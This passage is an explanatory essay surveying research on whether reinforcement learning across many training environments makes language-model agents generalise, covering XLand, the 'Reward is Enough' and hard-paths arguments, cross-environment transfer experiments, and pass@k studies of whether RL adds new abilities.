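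Models trained on 25 billion tasks also did better on new tasks than models of the same size trained on 200 million, and the gap was wider for the larger model. The researchers suggest that large models are especially prone to overfitting to a small pool, which means learning details of those tasks that don't help with new ones. This should worry the laboratories, whose language models are much larger than AdA, with its 353 million weights, and whose published task collections contain hundreds of thousands of tasks rather than billions. But a language model can already learn from its context before reinforcement learning starts, whereas AdA had to acquire that ability from practice.

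AdA could not solve a task that required using one object to move another, which humans could solve but which almost never comes up in XLand. AdA had become good at discovering the kinds of things that varied in training, while its controls and the basic physics stayed the same. XLand also has many tasks of intermediate difficulty, so an agent can progress gradually from easy tasks to hard ones. There may be no such gradual route from repairing a Python library to running an online shop.

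### Reward in a rich world

The most ambitious argument comes from "Reward is Enough", a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. AI researchers had usually given each ability its own objective, such as recognising objects for perception or predicting the next word for language. This worked well for each ability, but the abilities were hard to combine. The paper proposes that a single objective could produce all of these abilities. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would still have to tell dirty plates from clean ones, remember where things go, and perhaps persuade people to make less mess.

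The argument assumes that earning a lot of reward in a rich enough world requires all the abilities we associate with intelligence, and that a powerful enough learner will find a way to earn that reward. If both assumptions are true, such a learner will develop those abilities.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) criticises the hypothesis as too vague to mean much, and says the DeepMind team repeats it instead of offering specific evidence. Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) also rejects the hypothesis, arguing that reward maximisation cannot explain abilities such as language, perception, social intelligence and imitation.

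The first premise is easy to defend, because a world counts as rich only if doing well in it takes many abilities. But this makes the argument less useful to the laboratories, whose environments are mostly small. Fixing a bug in DeepChem, for example, doesn't require an agent to persuade anyone, and adding a thousand more repair tasks wouldn't change that. The argument therefore supports building richer environments more than building additional ones.

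### The hard paths hypothesis

The second premise is also open to question. In 2020, Richard Ngo asked how easily training could produce general intelligence. He separated two properties of a training environment: how much better a generally intelligent agent would do there than a narrow one, and whether there is an easy path to such an agent. A path is easy if small improvements in score lead towards general intelligence rather than some narrow trick. An environment can favour generally intelligent agents without offering an easy path to them. Ngo's hard paths hypothesis is that environments rarely push models towards general intelligence in a straightforward way, even when they consist of many separate tasks.

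His main evidence is that people have often overestimated how much general intelligence a task requires. Chess, Go and StarCraft seemed to require a lot of it until narrow programs mastered them. Training scores a model on particular tasks, so it reinforces a narrow solution as much as a general one that earns the same reward.

Human evolution produced general intelligence without anyone designing the environment for it, but this doesn't show that suitable environments are common. Only generally intelligent beings can ask how they came to exist, so they will always find that their ancestors' environment was suitable, however rare such environments are. Ngo imagines giving other animals as many neurons as humans have, without adding weight or energy use. He expects that most species would get better at what they already do and few would reach advanced mathematics, though he is unsure.

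In the room with eight buttons, an agent can learn to search in small steps, because each step increases its reward. An agent that avoids the button it has just tried without success gets slightly more reward than one that presses at random, and each further improvement in its searching adds a little more. Running a business for a year may be different, since an agent with a tenth of the necessary skills could get no reward at all.

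In DeepMind's experiments, practice did produce agents that could explore and adapt, but only after a good deal of engineering. Stooke and colleagues continually selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. In the first two generations, they also encouraged exploration by rewarding agents for achieving a goal and then undoing it. Without these measures, agents in the same world learned nothing useful. For AdA, selecting tasks by difficulty also worked much better than sampling them at random. A simpler network did not learn to adapt; it lacked attention, a mechanism for looking back at earlier experience.

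Language models have a better starting point. Ngo accepted GPT-3 as evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought, because it had gained such a wide range of abilities from predicting text. Pretraining also supplies many of the first successes that reinforcement learning needs, but it doesn't ensure that the model learns a general skill rather than thousands of separate tricks.

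### The shift towards environments

Laboratories are acting on the expectation that practice on many tasks will produce a general agent, although most of the public figures come from companies that profit from this training. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes the head of product for environments at Scale AI, which helps DeepMind, Meta and Apple train models. He or she said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This is the company's estimate of its own work and does not measure the share of laboratories' spending that goes to reinforcement learning.

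*RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, goes further, claiming that OpenAI used the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of progress therefore came entirely from later training, including more reinforcement learning. The *Workshop on Scaling Environments for Agents*, held by academic researchers at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, calls environments the essential "data" for agents and treats their diversity as something to scale up, like model size. The market for tasks and environments is large enough that Labelbox, which supplies them, sponsored Patel's interview with Amodei.

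Scale AI's executive was less confident than Amodei about what the training achieves. He told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens but there are "fundamental limitations". Kantrowitz expects models to diverge as laboratories choose what to train them on, with one good at accounting and another at booking concert tickets. These choices would matter less if practice on some tasks improved performance on others as widely as Amodei hopes.

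### Patel's dilemma

Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this spending is a reason to doubt that AGI is near. If models will soon learn on the job, as people do, there is little point in paying companies to teach them Excel and web browsing in advance. If they won't, AGI is not imminent, because no set of skills learned in advance can cover what a job requires.

Patel illustrates the second half with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook image classification problem and that it would be easy to train a model to do it. Patel argues that human workers are valuable because they don't need a training process built for each task. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody would find it worthwhile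 to build such a process for every small task in every workplace.

He also quotes Beren Millidge, who compares current training to expert systems, an earlier approach to AI in which companies paid specialists to turn their knowledge into explicit rules. Today the specialists write questions and worked examples instead. Millidge takes the models' need for so much of this work as a sign that they still lack the core ability to learn.

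Patel considers two replies. The first is that laboratories only need to train a superhuman AI researcher, which could then discover how to make machines learn properly. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that humans have worked on for most of a century. This reply also wouldn't explain why laboratories teach models to make PowerPoint slides. The second is that teaching a model a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel agrees for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company.

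The first half of the dilemma is weak because it treats practising skills and learning to learn as separate. When Patel asked Amodei why laboratories build so many environments, Amodei said that Anthropic wants enough variety for the model to generalise. It doesn't aim to teach every skill, just as the goal of pretraining isn't to show a model every possible combination of words. If the meta-learning argument is right, practice with Excel and thousands of other programs could teach a model to learn new programs quickly. AdA was similarly trained on tasks such as combining coloured spheres and cubes to make it better at learning new tasks, not because those tasks were useful.

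*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, also gives a more mundane answer, which is that reinforcement learning works now and learning on the fly does not. A company whose customers want financial models this year has a reason to teach its AI Excel, even if it expects a later AI to learn Excel unaided. So the spending reveals little about what the laboratories believe, and it isn't evidence that the training generalises.

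Researchers can test whether practice on many tasks teaches a model how to learn. If it does, language models trained in more environments should need fewer attempts to master an unfamiliar one with their weights fixed, even when it looks nothing like the old ones. AdA passed a version of this test inside XLand, where the new tasks had the same controls and physics as the old. For language models, the closest evidence comes from experiments that train a model in some environments and test it in others.

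## Does skill learned in one environment carry over to others?

Most experiments on this question use small open models. The skill these models learn carries over easily to new tasks in the same environment. It carries over much less to environments they weren't trained in, and training sometimes makes a model worse there.

### Five environments, one at a time

Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights in five text environments. The model shops in a simulated online store in WebShop, answers questions using a search engine in SearchQA, crafts items as in the game Minecraft in TextCraft, does household chores in ALFWorld, and moves around a grid in BabyAI. They trained a separate copy of each model in each environment, then tested every copy in all five.

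The researchers first checked whether skill carries over between tasks in one environment. They divided the tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7B model succeeded at them. After the model practised only easy shopping tasks in WebShop, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5 out of 100. A copy that practised the hard tasks scored 81.4. So the training taught the model something general about shopping, at least in WebShop.

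Between environments, the effect was far smaller. The 3B model gained about 51 points on average in the environment it trained in and about 3 points in the others. The 7B model gained about 41 and 3. This table shows how many points each copy of the 7B model gained or lost:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
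| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

Across both model sizes, 28 of the 40 held-out scores rose and 12 fell. The largest rise was in WebShop after training on SearchQA, and the model gained more points there than in SearchQA itself. Before training, it tended to paste the shopper's whole request into the search bar and then pick an irrelevant product. A plausible explanation is that it learned from SearchQA to search for the key details and find them in a long page of results, which also helps in WebShop.

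The largest fall is harder to explain. BabyAI lists the valid actions on every turn, which none of the other environments do. Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on this list and did badly without it. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B model trained with the same list and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4.

Transfer also depended on the test environment. Training in almost any environment helped with TextCraft and BabyAI, which need little background knowledge, but few models improved much at ALFWorld or SearchQA without training there. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, which gives a model no information about how to correct bad habits from earlier training.

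The researchers also had another language model classify the failures. Models trained in WebShop lost track of the situation, or of what they had already seen, in 4.3% of their failures there, compared with 21.9% for models trained elsewhere. These models seem to have learned to keep track of things partly one environment at a time, even though it sounds like a general skill.

### Training in several environments

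Xi and colleagues then trained the 7B model in one environment after another, and it mostly kept its old skills. A copy trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly better than the 80.9 of a copy trained only in TextCraft. Its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Copies trained in all five environments in turn scored about the same as one trained on a random mixture of them.

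This shows that one small model can hold five skills at once, but it gives little evidence about whether they would carry over to a sixth environment, because none was left over for testing. The experiments with two training environments are more informative because they left three for testing. In those experiments, adding a second training environment did not reliably improve performance in the others. A model trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, but only 23.0 after further training in BabyAI. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than training in the reverse order, perhaps because BabyAI gives more help and is easier to start with.

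### When every other score falls

At Meta, Liu and colleagues got worse results with Llama-3.1, a model with 8 billion weights. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (the simulated laboratory) and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box across a grid to a target without getting it stuck. The model needed demonstrations before it could make any progress in SciWorld, so their fullest comparison starts from a model that had already imitated some. They trained it in one environment for 150 rounds, repeated each run three times, and measured the percentage of tasks it completed:

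| Trained in | Gain there | ALFWorld (21.9 at start) | WebShop (38.3) | Sokoban (14.1) | SciWorld (18.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | – | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | 17.0 | – | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | 20.0 | 34.0 | – | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | +20.2 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | – |

All twelve scores in held-out environments fell. The model trained on household chores became excellent at them, but its laboratory score dropped by almost half. A developer who tested only in the trained environment would have seen steady progress and missed these declines.

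Both groups trained a model in ALFWorld and tested it in WebShop, with opposite results. The score of Xi and colleagues' 7B Qwen model rose from 28.6 to 34.3, while that of Liu and colleagues' Meta model fell from 38.3 to 30.5. The models come from different families, and the Meta model had recently been introduced to WebShop, so it had a newly learned skill to lose. But the Qwen model also learned WebShop and kept that skill through later training. It had trained there until its score levelled off, and a thoroughly learned skill may be harder to lose, though neither study tests this.

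### Why a box puzzle did less damage than housework

The model completed 18.0% of SciWorld's laboratory tasks before training, 13.0% after practising Sokoban and 10.0% after practising ALFWorld. Both kinds of practice made it worse, but ALFWorld did more harm even though it is more like SciWorld. In both ALFWorld and SciWorld, the agent walks between rooms and picks up and uses objects, whereas Sokoban is an abstract puzzle described by coordinates.

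Liu and colleagues conclude that realism matters less than how much information the model has to read at each step and how hard the task is to plan. They estimate the amount of information by counting characters, which average 3,114 per step in Sokoban and 1,572 in ALFWorld. They estimate planning difficulty by the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failure as 50. Training in SciWorld and Sokoban, which require both a lot of reading and many steps, damaged other skills least.

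Four environments are too few to establish this. The average number of steps is 33.9 in WebShop but hardly varies among the other three, from 42.0 in ALFWorld to 44.0 in Sokoban. Training in SciWorld also taught the model the least and did the least damage, so the damage might simply depend on how much the weights changed.

The researchers checked this by continuing the Sokoban training to 300 rounds. The gain in Sokoban reached 68.4 points, compared with 60.6 for ALFWorld, yet the average loss elsewhere was still smaller, at 4.7 points against 6.7. This supports their view. But the laboratory score had dropped to 9.7%, slightly below the ALFWorld result, so Sokoban's surprising advantage over housework on that test disappeared with longer training.

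A further experiment gives better evidence because it changes only the amount of text. In half of the training rollouts, the researchers added irrelevant details to what the model read. In ALFWorld, for example, a description might mention that the wall is blue. The goal, actions and reward stayed the same.

Adding distracting details helped most for a version of the model that had not seen the demonstrations. Its WebShop score began at 34.4% and fell to 15.2% after ordinary training in ALFWorld, but only to 23.8% with the added details. After training in Sokoban, the scores were 15.0% without the details and 24.8% with them. In both cases the details prevented about half of the loss. The benefit was mostly smaller for the model that had seen the demonstrations, and some Sokoban scores got worse. Still, adding details takes little effort, and the results suggest that models trained on tidy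 descriptions learn where relevant information appears rather than how to recognize it.

### Thinking aloud and earlier training

The same study tested whether a model does better when it writes out its reasoning before each action. After training in ALFWorld, the model completed 30.5% of the WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without it. Reasoning made less difference in ALFWorld, where one version of the model did slightly better without it (77%) than with it (73%).

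A model that acts without reasoning can learn reactions that work only in the environment where it trained, whereas reasoning lets it use information from its current situation. However, Liu and colleagues turned reasoning off during both training and testing, so part of the gap may come from the model having to shop without reasoning. Reasoning also did not always help. For example, the model trained in WebShop scored 12.5% at Sokoban without reasoning and 9.0% with it.

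Training on demonstrations between pretraining and reinforcement learning, a stage developers call mid-training, had a mixed effect. It protected skills in the environments the demonstrations covered, which were WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. Reinforcement learning in Sokoban cut the WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0% in the model without demonstrations, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% in the model with them. Skill in Sokoban, which the demonstrations did not cover, became more fragile. After training in WebShop, the Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0% in the model with demonstrations, but barely changed in the model without them, going from 12.5% to 12.8%.

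The WebShop and ALFWorld examples were the model's own attempts, including the failures. Seeing how an environment behaves was apparently enough to protect the skill. This makes held-out tests harder to interpret, because a model may still perform well in an environment left out of its reinforcement learning just because an earlier training stage covered it.

### Adding environments

Supporters of the laboratories' bet could accept all of these results, since they never expected a model trained in one environment to generalise. Their prediction is about how scores in new environments change as the number of training environments grows.

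*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models build environments. One model searches the web for real services to imitate, another writes the database and tools, and a third tests them and reports errors. The system produced 85 environments with 842 tools, in areas such as travel, commerce and office work. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights, first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. They repeated the training with random subsets of 50 and 75 environments.

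All three models scored higher on BFCL, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, when trained on more environments. The gain from 50 to 75 environments was larger than the gain from 75 to 85. Xu and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns and suggest that the later environments overlapped with earlier ones. But the first step added 25 environments and the second added only ten, so the first gain would be two and a half times as large even if every environment were equally useful.

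Reinforcement learning also produced only part of the improvement. The demonstrations alone raised the 8B model's BFCL score from 41.3 to 46.5, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 49.0. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations raised the BFCL score from 41.3 to 44.4 but lowered the model's score on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service conversations, from 32.3 to 29.1.

Across different systems, the number of training environments is a poor predictor of benchmark performance. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, their own 8B model, trained in 85 environments, averaged 33.4 over the benchmarks. A model trained in 191 environments from EnvScaler averaged 32.7, and one trained in 526 environments from Agent World Model averaged 28.7, slightly below the untrained model's 29.2. Training in hundreds of environments therefore does not guarantee improvement. The three systems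 also differ in their tasks and training methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of adding environments.

### Variety with the amount of practice fixed

Adding environments usually means adding training problems too. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two by keeping the number of problems fixed. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 problems that all asked it to write a function from examples of its inputs and outputs. They trained another on 5,000 of those problems and 5,000 of each of three other kinds: predicting a function's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a test fail.

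The copy with more varied training did better on mathematics, which neither copy had trained on. On new programming problems, it was slightly less likely to succeed on a single attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. Whether this reflects a new ability or easier access to an old one is disputed. By comparison, increasing the number of real programming problems from 25,000 to 81,000 did little for the same model, whose scores levelled off early with either number.

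For a fixed amount of practice, training on varied problems helped more than training on one kind. This shows that variety can help even when the environments are closely related. But the problems were all single-answer puzzles about short Python functions, so the result does not show that an agent trained in four shops could run a laboratory.

A model may also run out of things to learn from a fixed collection of environments. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one model writes new environments as it improves, alternating between designing an environment as a Python program and trying to solve it. As designer, it also writes a hint, and its reward is how much the hint raises the solver's success rate. If the solver succeeds 70% of the time with the hint and 30% without it, the designer's reward is 0.4. The designer gets no reward for an environment that is too easy or impossible,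 because the solver either doesn't need the hint or can't succeed even with it.

The designer therefore aims for environments just beyond what the solver can do alone. A model with 30 billion parameters trained this way on games scored an average of 5.3 points higher across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning than the best model trained on a fixed set. This is evidence that practice on games can help with quite different problems. The advantage could come from the variety of the environments, their difficulty, or both, since the designer adjusts the two together.

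### The same tasks through a different harness

A new environment usually changes several things at once: the agent may need different knowledge and a different plan, and it also faces new commands and kinds of messages. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the harness. They made three versions of each of five parts: the opening instructions, the tools, the feedback, how the harness trims a long history, and the procedure the agent must follow. Choosing one version of each part gives 3⁵ = 243 harnesses.

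Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion weights were trained on office-style tasks that involve working with files. After training in a single harness, the 30B model scored 59.8 on new tasks in that harness and averaged 48.1 in 18 others. The untrained model averaged 34.8 in those 18, so much of what the trained model learned carried over. But changing the harness still lowered the trained model's score by almost 12 points, even though the change had nothing to do with the work itself.

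A second copy trained in 18 harnesses, none of which were used in the test. It scored 59.6 in the first copy's harness, almost as high as the first copy, and 58.6 in the 18 unfamiliar test harnesses. These test harnesses were new combinations of parts that had all appeared in its training. Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, was a harder test because it was not built from those parts. The score there rose from 46.0 to 49.6, a much smaller gain.

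The choice of harnesses mattered more than their number. Bai and colleagues selected the 18 so that each pair of versions of different parts appeared together in exactly two harnesses. After training in these 18, the 4B model scored 52.8 in unfamiliar harnesses, compared with 37.3 after training in one. It scored 48.8 after training in three well-chosen harnesses and 47.9 after training in 18 random ones. Training in all 243 produced a lower score than training in the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the test harnesses. The total amount of training was the same, so the model had little practice in each of the 243.

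In the environment experiments, a model trained on household chores that fails in a shop may have learned something useful about planning but be unable to apply it through unfamiliar commands. Varying the commands during training takes much less work than building new environments and could recover some of the lost performance, though it would not teach the model anything about shops.

### How different is a held-out environment?

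A rise in a held-out score is only as informative as the test is different from the training. Zhang and colleagues turn their behavioural test for whether two environments are the same into a measure of distance:

distance(E, E′) = the largest value, over policies π in Π, of D(P(z₁…z_H | π, E), P(z₁…z_H | π, E′))

Here z₁…z_H is the record of the agent's observations, actions and feedback over H steps. P is the probability of each possible record when policy π acts in the environment, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The policies in Π serve as probes.

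The measure identifies duplicates, which have a distance of zero, but it is less useful for judging transfer, because two environments can be far apart on it and still require the same skill. Renaming every command in WebShop would make the records look completely different, but someone who knew the old names would need only a short glossary. SearchQA and WebShop also produce very different records, but the same way of searching works in both. The harness changes in Bai and colleagues' experiment would also count as changes of environment under this definition, because they alter what the agent sees and can do.

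Most held-out tests use the same format as the training tasks. Each of Xi and colleagues' five environments is a text conversation in which the model reasons and then acts, so a model that learns to do this reliably in one may improve in the others. Before training, the repair model's main problem was also wrongly formatted commands. Formatting commands correctly is useful but is a small part of what people mean by general agency.

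Training and test environments can also overlap in subject matter. EnvFactory's training environments include travel and commerce, and τ²-Bench tests agents in customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. After the full training, the 8B model's score rose from 32 to 44 for the airline, stayed at about 43 for the shop, and fell from 21.9 to 13.2 for the telephone company. The telephone score fell for all three model sizes, although Xu and colleagues report a higher average for each. This pattern would fit models that had learned about particular kinds of business, but the smallest model's airline score also fell, which doesn't fit.

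Pretraining is another source of overlap. WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI came out between 2018 and 2022, so the pretraining data for models from 2024 or later may include descriptions of them and examples of successful attempts, even if the environments were not used in reinforcement learning.

### From small models to large ones

DeepSeek's training was much larger in scale than these experiments. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes 85,000 prompts for agents and more than 1,800 synthetic environments. The final model went through thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning, compared with 150 in most of Liu and colleagues' runs. DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on post-training as on pretraining.

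DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in six areas: mathematics, programming, logic, general agent tasks, coding agents and search agents. It then used their output to teach a single model, and finished with one stage of reinforcement learning that mixed reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. DeepSeek says this mixture avoids the forgetting that often occurs when a model trains on one thing after another, the problem Meta's researchers observed. The company may have used specialists only because they are an efficient way to produce good examples, but it would not have needed a separate search specialist if practice in mathematics already made good search agents.

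DeepSeek says its synthetic environments greatly improved how well the model generalises as an agent. The final model's scores alone cannot confirm this, because the model also learned from the specialists and from the other tasks in the mixture.

Experiments on small models can reveal mechanisms that may also affect large ones, such as dependence on a particular interface or the loss of skills that training leaves out. They can also show that a high score in the training environment is poor evidence of general improvement. But they cannot show how much a large model would gain from its thousandth environment, because no controlled comparison here used more than 85. A frontier model also starts with far more knowledge, which could make transfer easier or leave less to gain from it.

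The evidence on whether larger models gain more is mixed. In held-out environments, Xi and colleagues' smaller model gained 3.3 points and their larger one gained 3.4. In the SPADE experiments, the advantage over fixed environments grew with model size for games, but the gain in multi-step tool use shrank from 10.3 points with 4 billion weights to 5.7 with 30 billion. In DeepMind's XLand, the larger model benefited more from a bigger pool of tasks.

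A more useful experiment would train copies of one large model in 100, 300 and 1,000 environments, give each copy the same total amount of practice, and then test them in environments that differ from the training ones in both subject and interface. Each copy would need its own full training run, which is cheap for a model with 4 billion weights but very expensive for models as large as those that laboratories sell.

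## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities or bring out existing ones?

A model that gets better at shopping after practising in WebShop may have learned something new, or it may have picked up the ability in pretraining and learned through practice to use it more consistently. The difference matters for the laboratories' bet because, if reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, pretraining limits what an agent can do. Training in more environments would then bring the agent closer to that limit without raising it.

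Researchers usually test this by giving the base model, which has not yet had reinforcement learning, many attempts at each problem. If it eventually solves every problem the trained model can solve, reinforcement learning probably added no new abilities.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

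pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A benchmark's score is the average over its problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and a base model solves each 5% of the time. After training, the model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 5% | 45% |
| pass@10 | 40% | 50% |
| pass@14 | 51% | 50% |
| pass@100 | 99.4% | 50% |

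The trained model is nine times as accurate as the base model on a single attempt, but the base model does better once each model gets 14 attempts. This is because training made one of the two problems easy for the model but left it unable to solve the other.

A model may be able to solve a problem that it never solves in testing. If its true success rate is 1% on each attempt, it has a 53% chance of failing 64 attempts in a row.

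### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion to versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. On six mathematics benchmarks, they allowed at least 128 attempts per problem, and 1,024 on two sets of competition problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Tests of programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

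The researchers also trained the 7B Qwen model themselves and tested it on 821 new mathematics problems as training went on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a math competition, at least once. A trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but that it also loses some others. Part of the loss comes from less varied answers. When they made the trained model's output as random as the base model's, it improved but still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts at each one.

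By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, raised the score at every k. The test can therefore detect new abilities when training adds them.

### Lucky answers and easy benchmarks

A common criticism is that lucky guesses can inflate scores at high k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once.

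Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model solved 25 of the hardest, and for 24 of those it had at least one sound solution. For AIME, they first removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning. Of the six hard problems they could judge clearly, the base model had a sound solution to five. The base models also caught up in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Luck therefore explains some of the successes but probably not the overall pattern.

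A stronger criticism concerns the choice of problems. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reject the view that reinforcement learning only reweights strategies the model already has. In a blog post about the work, they argue that the findings hold only for tasks where the base model already does well. For example, the 7B model reached 96.2% on one mathematics benchmark with 256 attempts, so training could add almost nothing. But this can't explain the results in the table above, where the base model solved only 69.1% of the problems and the trained model still fell behind.

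ProRL, a paper from May 2025, argues that a model trained for longer can solve problems that its base model fails even with extensive sampling. In Yue and colleagues' table, however, the model lost coverage as training continued. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) notes that ProRL's success came on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models are weak.

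### Learning when to reason

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to reason at length before answering. They sorted the sentences in that reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they found a set of numbers that, when added to the base model's internal activity, pushes the model towards producing that kind of sentence.

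They then built hybrids in which the base model writes the solution while the trained model runs alongside. When the two would choose different next tokens, software identifies the kind of reasoning the trained model is about to use and nudges the base model towards it. With models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base and trained models, although the software nudged only 5–12% of tokens. With distilled models, the hybrids closed 11% of the gap.

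Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning it already has, while distillation adds new kinds of reasoning. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' results. However, Venhoff's team fitted the nudges to the trained models' own output, so the nudges may contain some of what those models learned. The four models trained only by reinforcement learning all came from one family, and the tests covered only mathematics.

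### Combining old skills into new ones

A model that learns when to use its existing skills may gain a new one by using several of them in the right order. Yuan and colleagues tested this with functions that change strings of letters. For example, one function might reverse a string and another might replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet, so together they turn "cat" into "tac" and then "ubd".

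The model learned the separate functions before reinforcement learning started. Reinforcement learning on combinations of them then taught it to solve combinations it had never seen, including chains longer than any in training. The skill also carried over to a different task for which the model knew only the separate steps. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

The practice had to include combinations, because reinforcement learning on separate functions made the model better only at those functions. Similarly, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after training, models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills but almost always failed when a problem required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. A laboratory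 that wants an agent to research a market and then build a spreadsheet from the results may therefore need training environments that require both.

A model that has learned to combine two steps can often combine more. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The models learned to build expressions with structures they had never practised, but still struggled when most of the operations were in the right-hand part of the expression.

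Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has only learned separately. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model progress from chains of two sub-problems to chains of three to five, but only when the model had first imitated examples with two. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model knew each skill. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of four string functions. Accuracy stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. It was about 40% after training on worked combinations, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

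These results conflict with Yuan and colleagues' claim that knowing the separate functions is enough. A likely reason is that some combinations are much easier than others for a model to find by chance, and these easier combinations give reinforcement learning its first successes.

### Models with known pretraining

Outsiders can't easily prove that a commercial model's ability is new, because they don't know everything in its pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this by pretraining their own small models from scratch on computer-generated arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

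On problems of a familiar length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Gains reached 42 points when the practice problems were suitably difficult, and disappeared when they were much too hard.

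Differences in pretraining coverage could explain much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while the studies that found new abilities mostly used tasks it hardly covers.

Pretraining still limited what the models could learn. In another experiment, the researchers put the same kinds of problems in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When this setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, the model could not learn to solve problems in it through reinforcement learning, even though half the practice problems used it. When the setting made up 1% of the data and appeared only in very simple examples, the model learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations.

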